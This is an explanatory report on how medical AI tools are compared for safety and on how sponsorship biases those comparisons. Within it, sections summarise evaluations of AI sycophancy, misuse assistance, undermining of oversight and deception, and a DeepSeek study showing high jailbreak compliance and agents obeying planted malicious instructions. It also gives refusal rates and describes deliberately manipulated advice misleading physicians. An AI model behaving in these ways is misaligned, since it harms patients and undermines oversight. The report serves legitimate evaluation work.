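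OpenEvidence's announcement, *Mayo Clinic study*, describes the research as independent and "without any support, funding, or involvement from OpenEvidence". Even if that is true, Mayo stands to gain from OpenEvidence's success through its equity, which the announcement does not mention. Mayo's programme also offers start-ups credibility, which a programme director quoted by Entrepreneur calls a major advantage in winning customers. None of this shows that Hurt and colleagues held shares or favoured OpenEvidence in their ratings. The study's small number of cases is a bigger weakness than Mayo's investment.

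### Two competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing AI developers, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results that August under the shared title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when they conflicted, resisted tricks meant to defeat safety training, invented facts, or behaved deceptively.

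Each company had a reason to find faults in its competitor's models, but also a reason to be gentle, because the competitor was testing its models at the same time and both gained from appearing responsible. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for this testing, so it measured the models more than the finished products. Anthropic warned that it had developed its tests on its own models and knew those models better, which could bias the comparison for or against them.

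Some findings went against the interest of the company that reported them. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models, although it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models did well when instructions conflicted. By the reasoning above, these findings deserve more weight than a company's praise for itself.

In the tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more errors. Either company could have claimed that its own models were safer, depending on whether it treated a refusal as safe. The exercise did not cover medical advice, and newer models have replaced all six that were tested, so it is now useful to buyers mainly as a method.

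### The US government tests DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed.

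The American government had told CAISI to study Chinese models and openly wanted American companies to lead the market. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The government's interest in the outcome could have shaped what CAISI chose to measure. For instance, CAISI tested how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's misleading claims but included no equivalent test for American political claims.

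The choice of product may also have affected the results. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own computers but accessed some of the American models through their developers' services, which may add protections. A hospital that installed DeepSeek's model without further safeguards would be running the model much as CAISI did.

CAISI is a public body that sells no models, and it published its methods with its results. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a laboratory in China or a neutral country could repeat the tests. Modest bias in the choice of prompts also could not explain a gap as large as that between 94% and 8%. The gap is good evidence about resistance to deliberate misuse, but it does not show which model would give a patient safer advice.

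### What remedies fix and fail to fix

Disclosure helps readers judge which way a study might lean, but it doesn't correct any bias or show how large it is. It is also useful only if it is complete. A statement that a vendor did not fund a study is little help if the hospital that ran it owns part of the vendor. A useful statement would list all six kinds of stake, for the institution as well as the authors, and anyone who provided free access or technical help.

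Lundh and colleagues recommended that journals go beyond disclosure by requiring independent statistical analysis and making the raw data available, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Industry sponsored studies report more favorable findings*.

A team that fixes its analysis in advance can also publish the plan in a registry before it sees the models' answers. Veeva's *OpenEvidence safety and comparative efficacy of four LLMs in clinical practice* reproduces a registry entry for one such comparison, at a public health system near Boston. Readers can check the published paper against the entry, but the plan can still be biased if the team chooses weak rivals or easy cases. Sponsored studies in the Cochrane review were no more prone to selective reporting than the rest, so registration would probably remove only part of the effect of sponsorship.

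Outside control of the data means that someone other than the vendor holds the cases, collects the answers and arranges the grading. The vendor then cannot drop cases after seeing the results. It can still refuse to take part or withdraw, as vLex did from the Vals AI study, unless the contract commits it to publication in advance. The outside body may also have conflicts of interest, particularly if vendors pay for its tests.

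When a team publishes every answer, anyone can regrade them under a different definition of harm. Critics could then settle many disputes about the rubric or the judge without a new study. But published answers do not reveal cases the team removed or whole comparisons it never released. Patient privacy may rule out publication, and once the cases are public, developers can train on them.

A party with the opposite interest can repeat the study. If a vendor's competitor also finds the vendor's product safer, bias towards the vendor probably doesn't explain the result. The two parties can still share a mistake, such as a faulty answer key, or an interest, as two AI companies do in making medical AI look safe. They may also contradict each other, as the makers of antipsychotics did.

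Competitors can reduce the risk of a biased comparison by agreeing on the method before they start. Each could supply half of the test cases, and an outside group could grade all the answers blind. If product A is safer on both halves, B's maker cannot blame the choice of cases. If each product is safer on its own maker's half, the difference is probably due to the choice of cases.

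## Two 2026 studies of the same medical tools with opposite results

In June 2026, two research teams compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At NYU Langone, doctors rated the general models' answers higher. In a study led by Jean Feng, an epidemiologist and biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answers. In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of product the doctors preferred. NYU's clinicians had typed theirs into a version of GPT, while Feng's came from OpenEvidence users. A hospital might have bought a different product depending on which paper it read, but neither paper shows that any of these products is safer than another.

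### The NYU Langone study

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), based mainly at NYU Langone, posted the first version of their paper in December 2025. It used 1,000 public questions, half from MedQA and half from HealthBench. The final version, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, added a test on 100 real queries. The journal also published a *Peer Review File* with the reviewers' objections, the team's replies and many of the results.

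The team sampled the 100 queries from those clinicians had entered into NYU's own GPT system during routine care. In February 2026 it gave them to three general models, two clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which base their answers on medical sources) and Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears with ordinary search results. Twelve US physicians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. Three of the twelve, chosen at random, marked each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity for clinicians, and flagged any harmful or invented content.

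| Product | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All the statistically significant differences were between the top three products and the bottom three, so the study does not establish an order within either group.

UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, Google AI Overview 6% and the others 1% to 3%. The team excluded refusals from the scores, which left 74 queries that all six products answered. UpToDate's average therefore covers only questions it answered. If each refusal had scored 1, the average would have fallen from 3.17 to about 2.76. But some of those refusals may have been appropriate, and a doctor who gets no answer can look elsewhere.

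The graders often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, although most disagreements were by a single point. Yet all twelve graders ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. Both results are possible because each grader marked about 25 answers per product, enough for much of the disagreement to average out. Averaging does not remove a preference that the graders share, such as a liking for fluent prose. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, said in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that she was not surprised clinicians had a better experience with the more conversational general models.

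OpenEvidence's lowest mark, 2.84, was for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Clarity would then account for more than half of its gap to each general model, if those models' clarity scores were close to their overall averages. Clarity matters to a busy doctor, but a badly organised answer is not necessarily dangerous.

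### No detectable difference in harm

The six products did not differ significantly in flagged harm (p = 0.55) or in invented content (p = 0.42). The study ranks the products by answer quality but does not show that they differ in safety.

It does not show that the products are equally safe either, because the graders may have flagged very few answers. The team compared harm flags with Cochran's Q and obtained exactly 4.00. With six products, two flagged answers from different products, on different questions, would give that value, though larger counts can also produce it. Even a product with no flagged answers in the 74 complete cases could have a true rate of harm as high as 4.0%. McNemar's exact test could have detected a difference between two products only if one had at least six flagged answers where the other had none.

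The general models also led on the four-point safety score, but graders gave the top mark only to answers that included unprompted warnings and explained when to escalate. An answer could lose a point for leaving out a warning the doctor did not need.

The strongest hint of a safety difference comes from 101 notes that graders attached to low scores. The team sorted the notes by type of error, and one note could count under several types. OpenEvidence had 12 safety-critical omissions, Google AI Overview had 8, GPT-5.2 and Claude had 4 each, UpToDate had 3 and Gemini had 2. This is weak evidence because the notes were optional, the team chose the categories afterwards and several notes may concern the same answer. OpenEvidence also drew more complaints overall, and safety-critical omissions made up about a quarter of the recorded errors for both OpenEvidence (12 of 52) and Gemini (2 of 8).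 A new study could test this difference properly by defining such omissions in advance.

### What peer review changed

The paper's first version had no clinician graders. GPT-4.1 scored the HealthBench answers, including those from GPT-5. A reviewer called this circular because OpenAI had made both models and written the benchmark. The reviewer also objected that the models might have trained on the public questions, that the paper did not look for harmful advice, and that it drew conclusions about whole categories from two clinical tools and three general models.

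In response, the team added the private queries, the physicians and the harm flags, dropped the comparison between categories, and replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three LLM judges. It also removed figures on how many doctors use the clinical tools, which appeared to come from company material, and softened its claims about specialised products.

Other problems remained after the revision:

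- The three LLM judges for HealthBench were the same three general models that the study was comparing. The team agreed to treat the physicians' grades as its primary evidence.
- Researchers typed queries into the clinical tools' websites by hand but reached the general models through APIs. The reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The team declined because layout is part of what a clinician uses.
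- The team sorted errors only after the grading and had no planned analysis of how the products failed.
- The study did not measure the quality of citations, which is one of the main reasons to use a clinical tool.

The team chose not to reformat the answers. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare products, but it makes it harder to tell whether a low score came from the underlying model, the website or the way researchers copied the answer.

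The general models also had the advantage of being tested later on the public questions. Between the two versions of the paper, the team replaced all three general models with newer ones, which it tested in February 2026. The clinical tools' answers to those questions dated from September to November 2025, and OpenEvidence's were about five months older than the general models'. The team put the 100 real queries to every product in February, so those results do not have this problem.

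### The Real-POCQi study

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached Feng's group about running another comparison, according to Palmer (2026) in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* Less than two weeks later, the researchers published a preprint, which has not been peer reviewed.

Its main test set, Real-POCQi (Real-world Point-Of-Care Queries), contains 620 questions that US physicians asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. The researchers sampled by medical specialty and aimed for equal numbers of questions with and without patient details. They excluded questions from the middle of a conversation and used Claude Opus 4.6 to reword the rest slightly so that nobody could identify a patient. They also included 187 questions from HealthBench.

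OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, about two-fifths of them active users of its product, and 149 completed the survey. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty with two anonymous, identically formatted answers side by side. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. For each of five criteria, the physician chose the better answer or called the two about equal.

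The researchers reported a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a product won minus the percentage it lost. A product that won 45% of its comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest would have a win difference of 25 points. The table gives OpenEvidence's win difference against the three general models.

| Criterion | Main analysis | HealthBench questions | Graders without an OpenEvidence account | OpenEvidence's answer was the shorter |
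|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 14.1 | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 24.7 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 28.1 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 18.8 | 30.6 | 12.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but they do not measure how much better the preferred answers were. When the researchers counted only "much better" as a win and "much worse" as a loss, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6.

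None of the five criteria measured whether an answer could hurt a patient. If a physician preferred the more accurate of two answers, the data would look the same whether both were safe or both were dangerous. A hospital therefore cannot use this result to claim that OpenEvidence is safer.

### The two studies side by side

| | NYU Langone | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | *Nature Medicine*, 12 June 2026 | Preprint, late June 2026 |
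| Case source | Clinicians' queries to NYU's GPT system | Physicians' queries to OpenEvidence |
| Number of cases | 100, of which 74 had answers from every product; also 1,000 public questions | 620; also 187 from HealthBench |
| Graders | 12 US physicians, with no known matching to specialty | 149 US physicians, matched to specialty |
| Grading method | One answer at a time, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
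| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity; flags for harm and invention | Accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking, completeness |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate, February 2026 for the real queries | OpenEvidence, June 2026 |
| Access | API for general models, website for clinical tools | API for every product |
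| Interests | Senior author declared consulting for Google; OpenEvidence alleges a competing NYU product | OpenEvidence supplied the queries, helped plan and ran data collection, and paid the graders |
| Quality result | General models scored 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 | OpenEvidence ahead by 25 to 39 points |
| Harm result | No significant difference (p = 0.55) | Not graded |

### The dispute over interests

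Spichak reports that OpenEvidence accused the NYU team of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* to demand a retraction and a public apology. The company says that the team had asked for access to its API to power a competing in-house medical AI, that it declined, and that "this paper coincidentally appeared".

Eric Oermann, the paper's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and NYU required. The declared interests include his consulting for Google, whose Gemini model had the highest score.

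The team submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before it came out. A refusal in 2026 therefore could not have prompted the study, but an earlier one could have. If members of the team were building a competing product, readers should know about it, but it is unclear which result such an interest would favour. The finding that general models beat specialised tools would help a hospital product built on GPT and weaken the case for one that relied on specialised medical training.

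OpenEvidence's other main complaint was contamination. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the general models had been trained on the test questions and answers. That is a fair criticism of the MedQA and HealthBench results, but it cannot explain the scores on NYU's private queries. The company also objected that the NYU team had not been transparent about how it selected those queries.

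Feng's paper discloses that OpenEvidence co-developed the data collection plan, carried it out and paid the physicians. None of the authors is affiliated with the company. They specified the analysis in advance, Feng ran it without knowing which product was which, and the team published every question, answer and rating.

These precautions protect the analysis much better than they protect the earlier stages. According to Palmer's chronology, OpenEvidence approached the researchers on about 15 June and the first emails to physicians went out on 16 June, which left little time for outsiders to shape the plan. Nadler also argued that a benchmark written by an AI company can favour that company's model, and the same concern applies to queries that OpenEvidence supplied for a test of its own product.

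### Testing the explanations

Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, each study may have tested its best-performing tool on the kind of question that tool handles best. Both results could then be correct, and a hospital would need to know which kind of question its staff will ask.

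Oermann suggested to Palmer that question length mattered, because NYU's clinicians asked short questions while those in Feng's study were far longer. The 20 sample questions in Feng's paper make this less convincing, since their median length is about 12 words and the longest is 30.

The case source cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both teams drew questions from HealthBench and still reached opposite results. On those questions, OpenEvidence trailed the general models in the NYU study, but physicians in Feng's study preferred its answers. Its accuracy lead in Feng's study was about 11 points smaller on HealthBench than on its own users' queries. The case source may have caused that gap, but a gap of that size could also arise by chance (p is roughly 0.10).

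The two studies used different criteria, which probably widened the gap between their results. Only the NYU graders judged clarity, where OpenEvidence was weakest, and only Feng's physicians judged sources, where it had its largest lead. But the difference in criteria cannot explain why the two groups disagreed about completeness, which both judged. Incomplete content was the most common complaint about OpenEvidence in the NYU graders' notes, while Feng's physicians preferred OpenEvidence on completeness by 31 points.

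Two of the three general models changed between the studies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both, as a preview version in the first. It scored well above OpenEvidence in February and finished behind it in June. New versions of GPT and Claude cannot explain that reversal, but a change in OpenEvidence could. The company does not give OpenEvidence version numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much it changed in those four months.

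How each team accessed OpenEvidence may matter even more. Feng's team used the API, partly because copying answers from the website can cut them short or spoil their formatting. The NYU team had to use the website. Answers damaged this way would look incomplete and badly organised, which were the two most common complaints about OpenEvidence in the NYU notes, ahead of safety-critical omissions. That copying damaged the answers is only a hypothesis, but the NYU team could check it by comparing its stored answers with screenshots, if it kept any. Search and temperature settings are unlikely to explain the opposite results, because both teams let the general models search the web and set their temperature to zero.

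Feng's larger panel of graders, matched by specialty, was better placed to spot errors in specialised answers. But the panel was highly selected, since only 1.2% of the physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. Those who use OpenEvidence preferred it on accuracy by 34 points, compared with 23 for those without an account. Familiarity may therefore have increased its lead, but it cannot explain why non-users also preferred it, unless the few who responded already favoured the company.

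Oermann's work for Google probably does not explain the NYU result. The graders did not know which product wrote each answer, GPT and Claude also beat the clinical tools, and Google's own AI Overview did poorly. In Feng's study, payment from OpenEvidence might have influenced physicians who guessed that its product was in the test. But the team also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers, and these LLMs generally ranked OpenEvidence first too, though they often ranked the other products differently from the physicians. Payment could not have affected the LLMs' rankings, and any preference for their own answers would have counted against OpenEvidence. The company's influence over the queries and recruitment is a more serious concern than its payments.

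A combination of causes fits the evidence better than any single one. Differences in access or in the OpenEvidence version could explain the reversals on HealthBench and completeness, which the other explanations don't account for well. The case source and the criteria probably added to the difference between the two studies' results.

### An experiment to separate them

Without running any product again, researchers could first ask the twelve NYU physicians to grade a random sample of Feng's published answers, using their original four criteria and harm flags. If the physicians preferred OpenEvidence, as Feng's panel had, the graders and criteria would not explain the reversal. If they preferred the general models, the grading would explain it, and each panel could then use the other's criteria to show whether the graders or the criteria were responsible.

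The next step would be for an outside group to run a new test with 100 queries from each source. The group would submit all 200 queries in the same week to the same versions of the three general models, and to OpenEvidence through both its website and its API. Graders from both panels would mark the resulting 1,000 answers without knowing which product gave each answer or where the query came from.

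- If OpenEvidence led only on its own users' queries, the case source would be the main cause.
- If it led through the API but not through the website, access would be the main cause.
- If it led everywhere, even with NYU's graders and criteria, a change in the products since February would be the likeliest explanation.

NYU would have to share its queries, at least with the outside group. So far it has published its grading criteria and some sample queries, but not the full set. Two hundred queries would also be too few to compare rates of harm.

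### After the two studies

The July 2026 revision of NOHARM, unlike Feng's study, measured harm directly. The four clinical tools it tested, including OpenEvidence, showed potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models, according to Palmer. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the differences among the four tools were not. This is better evidence about safety than either June study provides, and it favours the clinical tools.

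The study still has limits. UpToDate did not take part. The researchers had also shown companies their results from an earlier manual test and had published sample cases. This gave the companies a chance to adjust their products, although there is no evidence that any did.

Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would grant API access case by case, and only if it could be "very vocal" in advising researchers on their methods. Some of that advice may be useful, since Nadler objects to tests that models have memorised. But a company that can refuse access to researchers who reject its advice has considerable influence over which future comparisons take place.

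OpenEvidence released new models in September, so neither June study describes what a hospital would get today.

Hospitals continued to adopt OpenEvidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence* describes agreements with Mount Sinai in March and Cedars-Sinai in May, and OpenEvidence announced another with NewYork-Presbyterian in July. By December the company was offering free deployments across whole hospital systems (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

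NYU Langone reached its own agreement with OpenEvidence in October 2026. They said in a joint announcement that they would build the tool into NYU's electronic patient records, so that clinicians can get answers that take account of the patient's details. The agreement covers NYU's hospitals, outpatient clinics and community health centres. It does not show which June study was right, because a hospital may choose a product for many reasons besides its score in a comparison. Neither study tested OpenEvidence with a patient's full record attached, which is how NYU's clinicians will be able to use it.

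## Evidence from people using the models

In both June 2026 studies of OpenEvidence, doctors graded finished answers but did not make decisions with a product's help. In a hospital, someone decides what to ask, reads the reply and chooses whether to follow it. Each of these steps can change how many patients are harmed.

### How users can change a ranking

Most comparison studies give the model every fact it needs, but a patient at home may not mention that she takes a blood thinner because she doesn't know it matters. A model that asks about her medicines will then do better than one that answers immediately. Users can also misread a correct answer, follow a wrong one or ignore good advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that what clinicians tell a model can make its advice more accurate or more harmful.

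Suppose model A gives unsafe advice in 4% of cases and model B in 6%. Doctors catch only a quarter of A's mistakes because they look plausible, but two-thirds of B's because they are obvious. Doctors then miss unsafe advice in 3% of cases with A and 2% with B, so B is safer in use even though A is safer alone. If doctors caught the same share of both models' mistakes, A would also be safer in use.

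To find out which of these happens, researchers would have to randomly assign users to rival models and compare their decisions. Bean and colleagues' Oxford trial of medical decisions by members of the public is directly relevant, but its results are not covered here. The trials below mostly involve doctors. They compare AI help with no help, or sound advice with bad advice, and none compares rival models.

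### NOHARM's physicians

Alongside their benchmark of harmful advice, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study of 101 American physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions:

- internet search and reference works, without AI;
- a chat window with GPT-5.4;
- any resource the physician liked, including commercial medical AI tools.

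Every physician worked under all three conditions, in varying order, so a few very good physicians could not make one condition look better. The team scored the 606 plans with the same rubrics and automatic grader it used for the models. Plans scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one without it. The gains were modest, and physicians with AI help still scored below the leading models working alone.

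The main outcome was the benchmark's severity-weighted F1 score. A higher score suggests less potential for harm, but it is not a count of dangerous plans, and no patient received any of the treatment.

Physicians made little use of the assistant. The 222 conversations came from 72 of the 101 physicians, so more than a quarter seem never to have sent it a message, and the average conversation had 1.8 exchanges. Many physicians left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Adding all its suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved, which means that each had thought of things the other missed. The gap between physicians who used AI and those who did not was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions, but physicians who chose to use it may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

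Users' habit of leaving advice unused could shrink a real difference between models. Suppose doctors think of 60% of the necessary actions themselves and adopt half of the further ones a model suggests. If model A suggests 90% of the actions the doctors missed and model B suggests 80%, the final plans contain 78% of the necessary actions with A and 76% with B, so a ten-point gap between the models becomes a two-point gap between the plans.

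In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. This is consistent with NOHARM only if "worsened" means worse than the model alone, because NOHARM's physicians did better with AI than without it.

The third condition also produced the figure that OpenEvidence publicised. The company's tool led all other outside chatbots combined by 22.3% to 19.8%, a difference of about five of the 202 plans that physicians wrote with a free choice of tools. OpenEvidence calls this kind of preference the most demanding test of a clinical tool, arguing that physicians can tell within a few queries whether an AI is good enough. But physicians may prefer a tool because it is free, fast or familiar, none of which makes its advice safe. Wu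 and colleagues found that only some tools were associated with higher scores. They made that comparison afterwards, among physicians who had picked their own tools, so it cannot rank the tools either.

### Doctors given harmful advice

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint that tested hospitals' common assumption that a doctor will catch a model's mistakes. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurological intensive care with AI advice attached. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation.

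The preprint has not been peer reviewed. The researchers also designed the advice to mislead, so the 49.4% figure does not estimate how often doctors follow a model's ordinary mistakes. And detecting manipulation is harder than noticing one bad recommendation. Still, doctors avoided the harmful choice about half the time, although almost none realised someone had tampered with the advice. A hospital therefore cannot count on its doctors to report a faulty model, even when they overrule it.

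People also miss ordinary mistakes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients and missed, on average, two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

People who appear to over-trust an AI would sometimes have made the same mistake without it, because some cases mislead both people and models. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and physicians could not see it, they still made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Without this control group, the whole 57% would have been attributed to the AI. Seeing the suggestion may have added about 16 percentage points, but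 the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

In two studies, training physicians in AI and having them record their own judgement first did not stop AI errors from lowering their performance. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received advice without them. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians interpreted heart sounds with an AI that gradually became less reliable. Their accuracy fell as the AI's reliability did, even when they had to record their own judgement first.

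People may be slow to learn from experience that an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that wrongly sorted fictitious patients by whether they would respond strongly to a drug. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, which was enough to work out that the sorting was wrong, but they struggled to learn this.

A model's correct advice may not make up for the harm done by its incorrect advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having no explanation. If experienced doctors react the same way, a model's unsafe answers matter more than its average accuracy suggests. But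 experienced doctors may react differently, since they have more knowledge to set against a confident explanation.

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a study of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw a simple AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for those without AI, so the flawed advice did not make their choices worse. Always following the AI would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time.

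The sepsis and neurology results need not conflict, because the sepsis system made ordinary mistakes and nobody had designed its advice to lead physicians towards harm. Sivaraman and colleagues also tested less prescriptive advice, meant to leave physicians more room to reason, and physicians who received it chose optimally only 42.9% of the time. The form of the advice made a difference of 13 percentage points, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

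Human review probably prevents a good deal of harm, though how much depends on the task, the kind of error and the interface the doctor uses. It is a poor reason to ignore differences between models. If doctors act on half of all unsafe advice, a model that gives unsafe advice in 4% of cases leads to unsafe decisions in 2%, and a model that gives it in 2% of cases leads to them in 1%, so the first model still leads to twice as many.

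### Penda Health's clinics

Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the notes as a clinician completed each part of the record. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to open, and red for a warning the clinician had to read before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision.

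Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. After some left, 57 had it and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives results for the main period, from 1 March to 18 April 2025.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
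|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits is a fall of 7.2 percentage points. Together with the relative reduction, this implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and still found them in about 49% of visits with it.

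Agreement between the raters was only fair (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29), and they reviewed notes without seeing the patients. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could therefore improve the ratings more than it improves care. This concern applies most to history-taking, where the effect was largest.

Patients' own reports were less conclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome recorded. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take about 24,000 answers per group, and Penda had fewer than 8,000. The tool could therefore have had a worthwhile benefit or no benefit.

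OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, selected the physician raters, and employs seven of the 18 authors. The random assignment and blinded rating limit how much this conflict of interest could have biased the main result. The physicians' ratings showed a 12.7% reduction in treatment errors, which is a better figure to quote than the 21.5% from ratings of the visits by OpenAI's own GPT-4.1.

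The study compared GPT-4o with no AI, so it cannot show whether another model would have been safer. It does suggest that outcomes depend a lot on how a model is introduced. In February, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% (interval −3.0% to 11.1%). Penda then added coaching, individual feedback and guidance from enthusiastic colleagues, and the reduction roughly tripled with the same model. The two intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of the change, and errors in ordering tests did not follow the pattern. But a hospital that chose the better of two models could easily get worse results than one that chose the other and introduced it more effectively.

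### Silent running, staged introduction and monitoring

A hospital can learn some of this before it relies on a product. In silent running, the model answers real cases as they arrive, but neither the patients nor the people treating them see the answers. Graders can count unsafe answers on the hospital's own mix of cases, with its own records and abbreviations. Running two models silently on the same patients gives a paired comparison. The hospital needs a rule for what to do if a grader finds that a model spotted a danger the doctor missed.

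When a model runs silently, with its advice hidden from users, evaluators cannot learn how people respond to that advice. Silent running also works better for a tool that reads records than for a chatbot, because a chatbot's later answers depend on the user's replies.

Penda gave AI Consult to some clinicians and ran it silently in the background for the rest, so Korom and colleagues could see which warnings the second group would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly acting on them. After Penda made the tool more reliable and started coaching, the share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for those without it.

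A staged introduction gives the product to a few users first and extends it to others if there is no serious trouble. This can reveal problems that no test of the model's answers would find. When Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic, they discovered that simultaneous requests slowed the tool until its advice came too late, so they rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average. They also found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. If a hospital chooses the first users at random, as Penda did, the others serve as a control group.

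Small pilots can miss rare harms. Penda's team had earlier reviewed 99 usable outputs from a previous version and judged none unsafe, but the true rate could still have been 3%. If a harm affects one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 500 patients has a 61% chance of including no cases.

Incident monitoring continues after everyone has the product. Staff report injuries and near misses, and reviewers check what the model advised in each case. Because monitoring covers every patient, it can pick up rare or unexpected harms. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. That is only mildly reassuring, since staff can report only the problems they notice. Suppose a product harms one patient in 10,000. In a network with 1,000 visits a day, it will harm someone about every ten days, but if staff recognise and report one case in ten, managers will hear of one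 about every 100 days.

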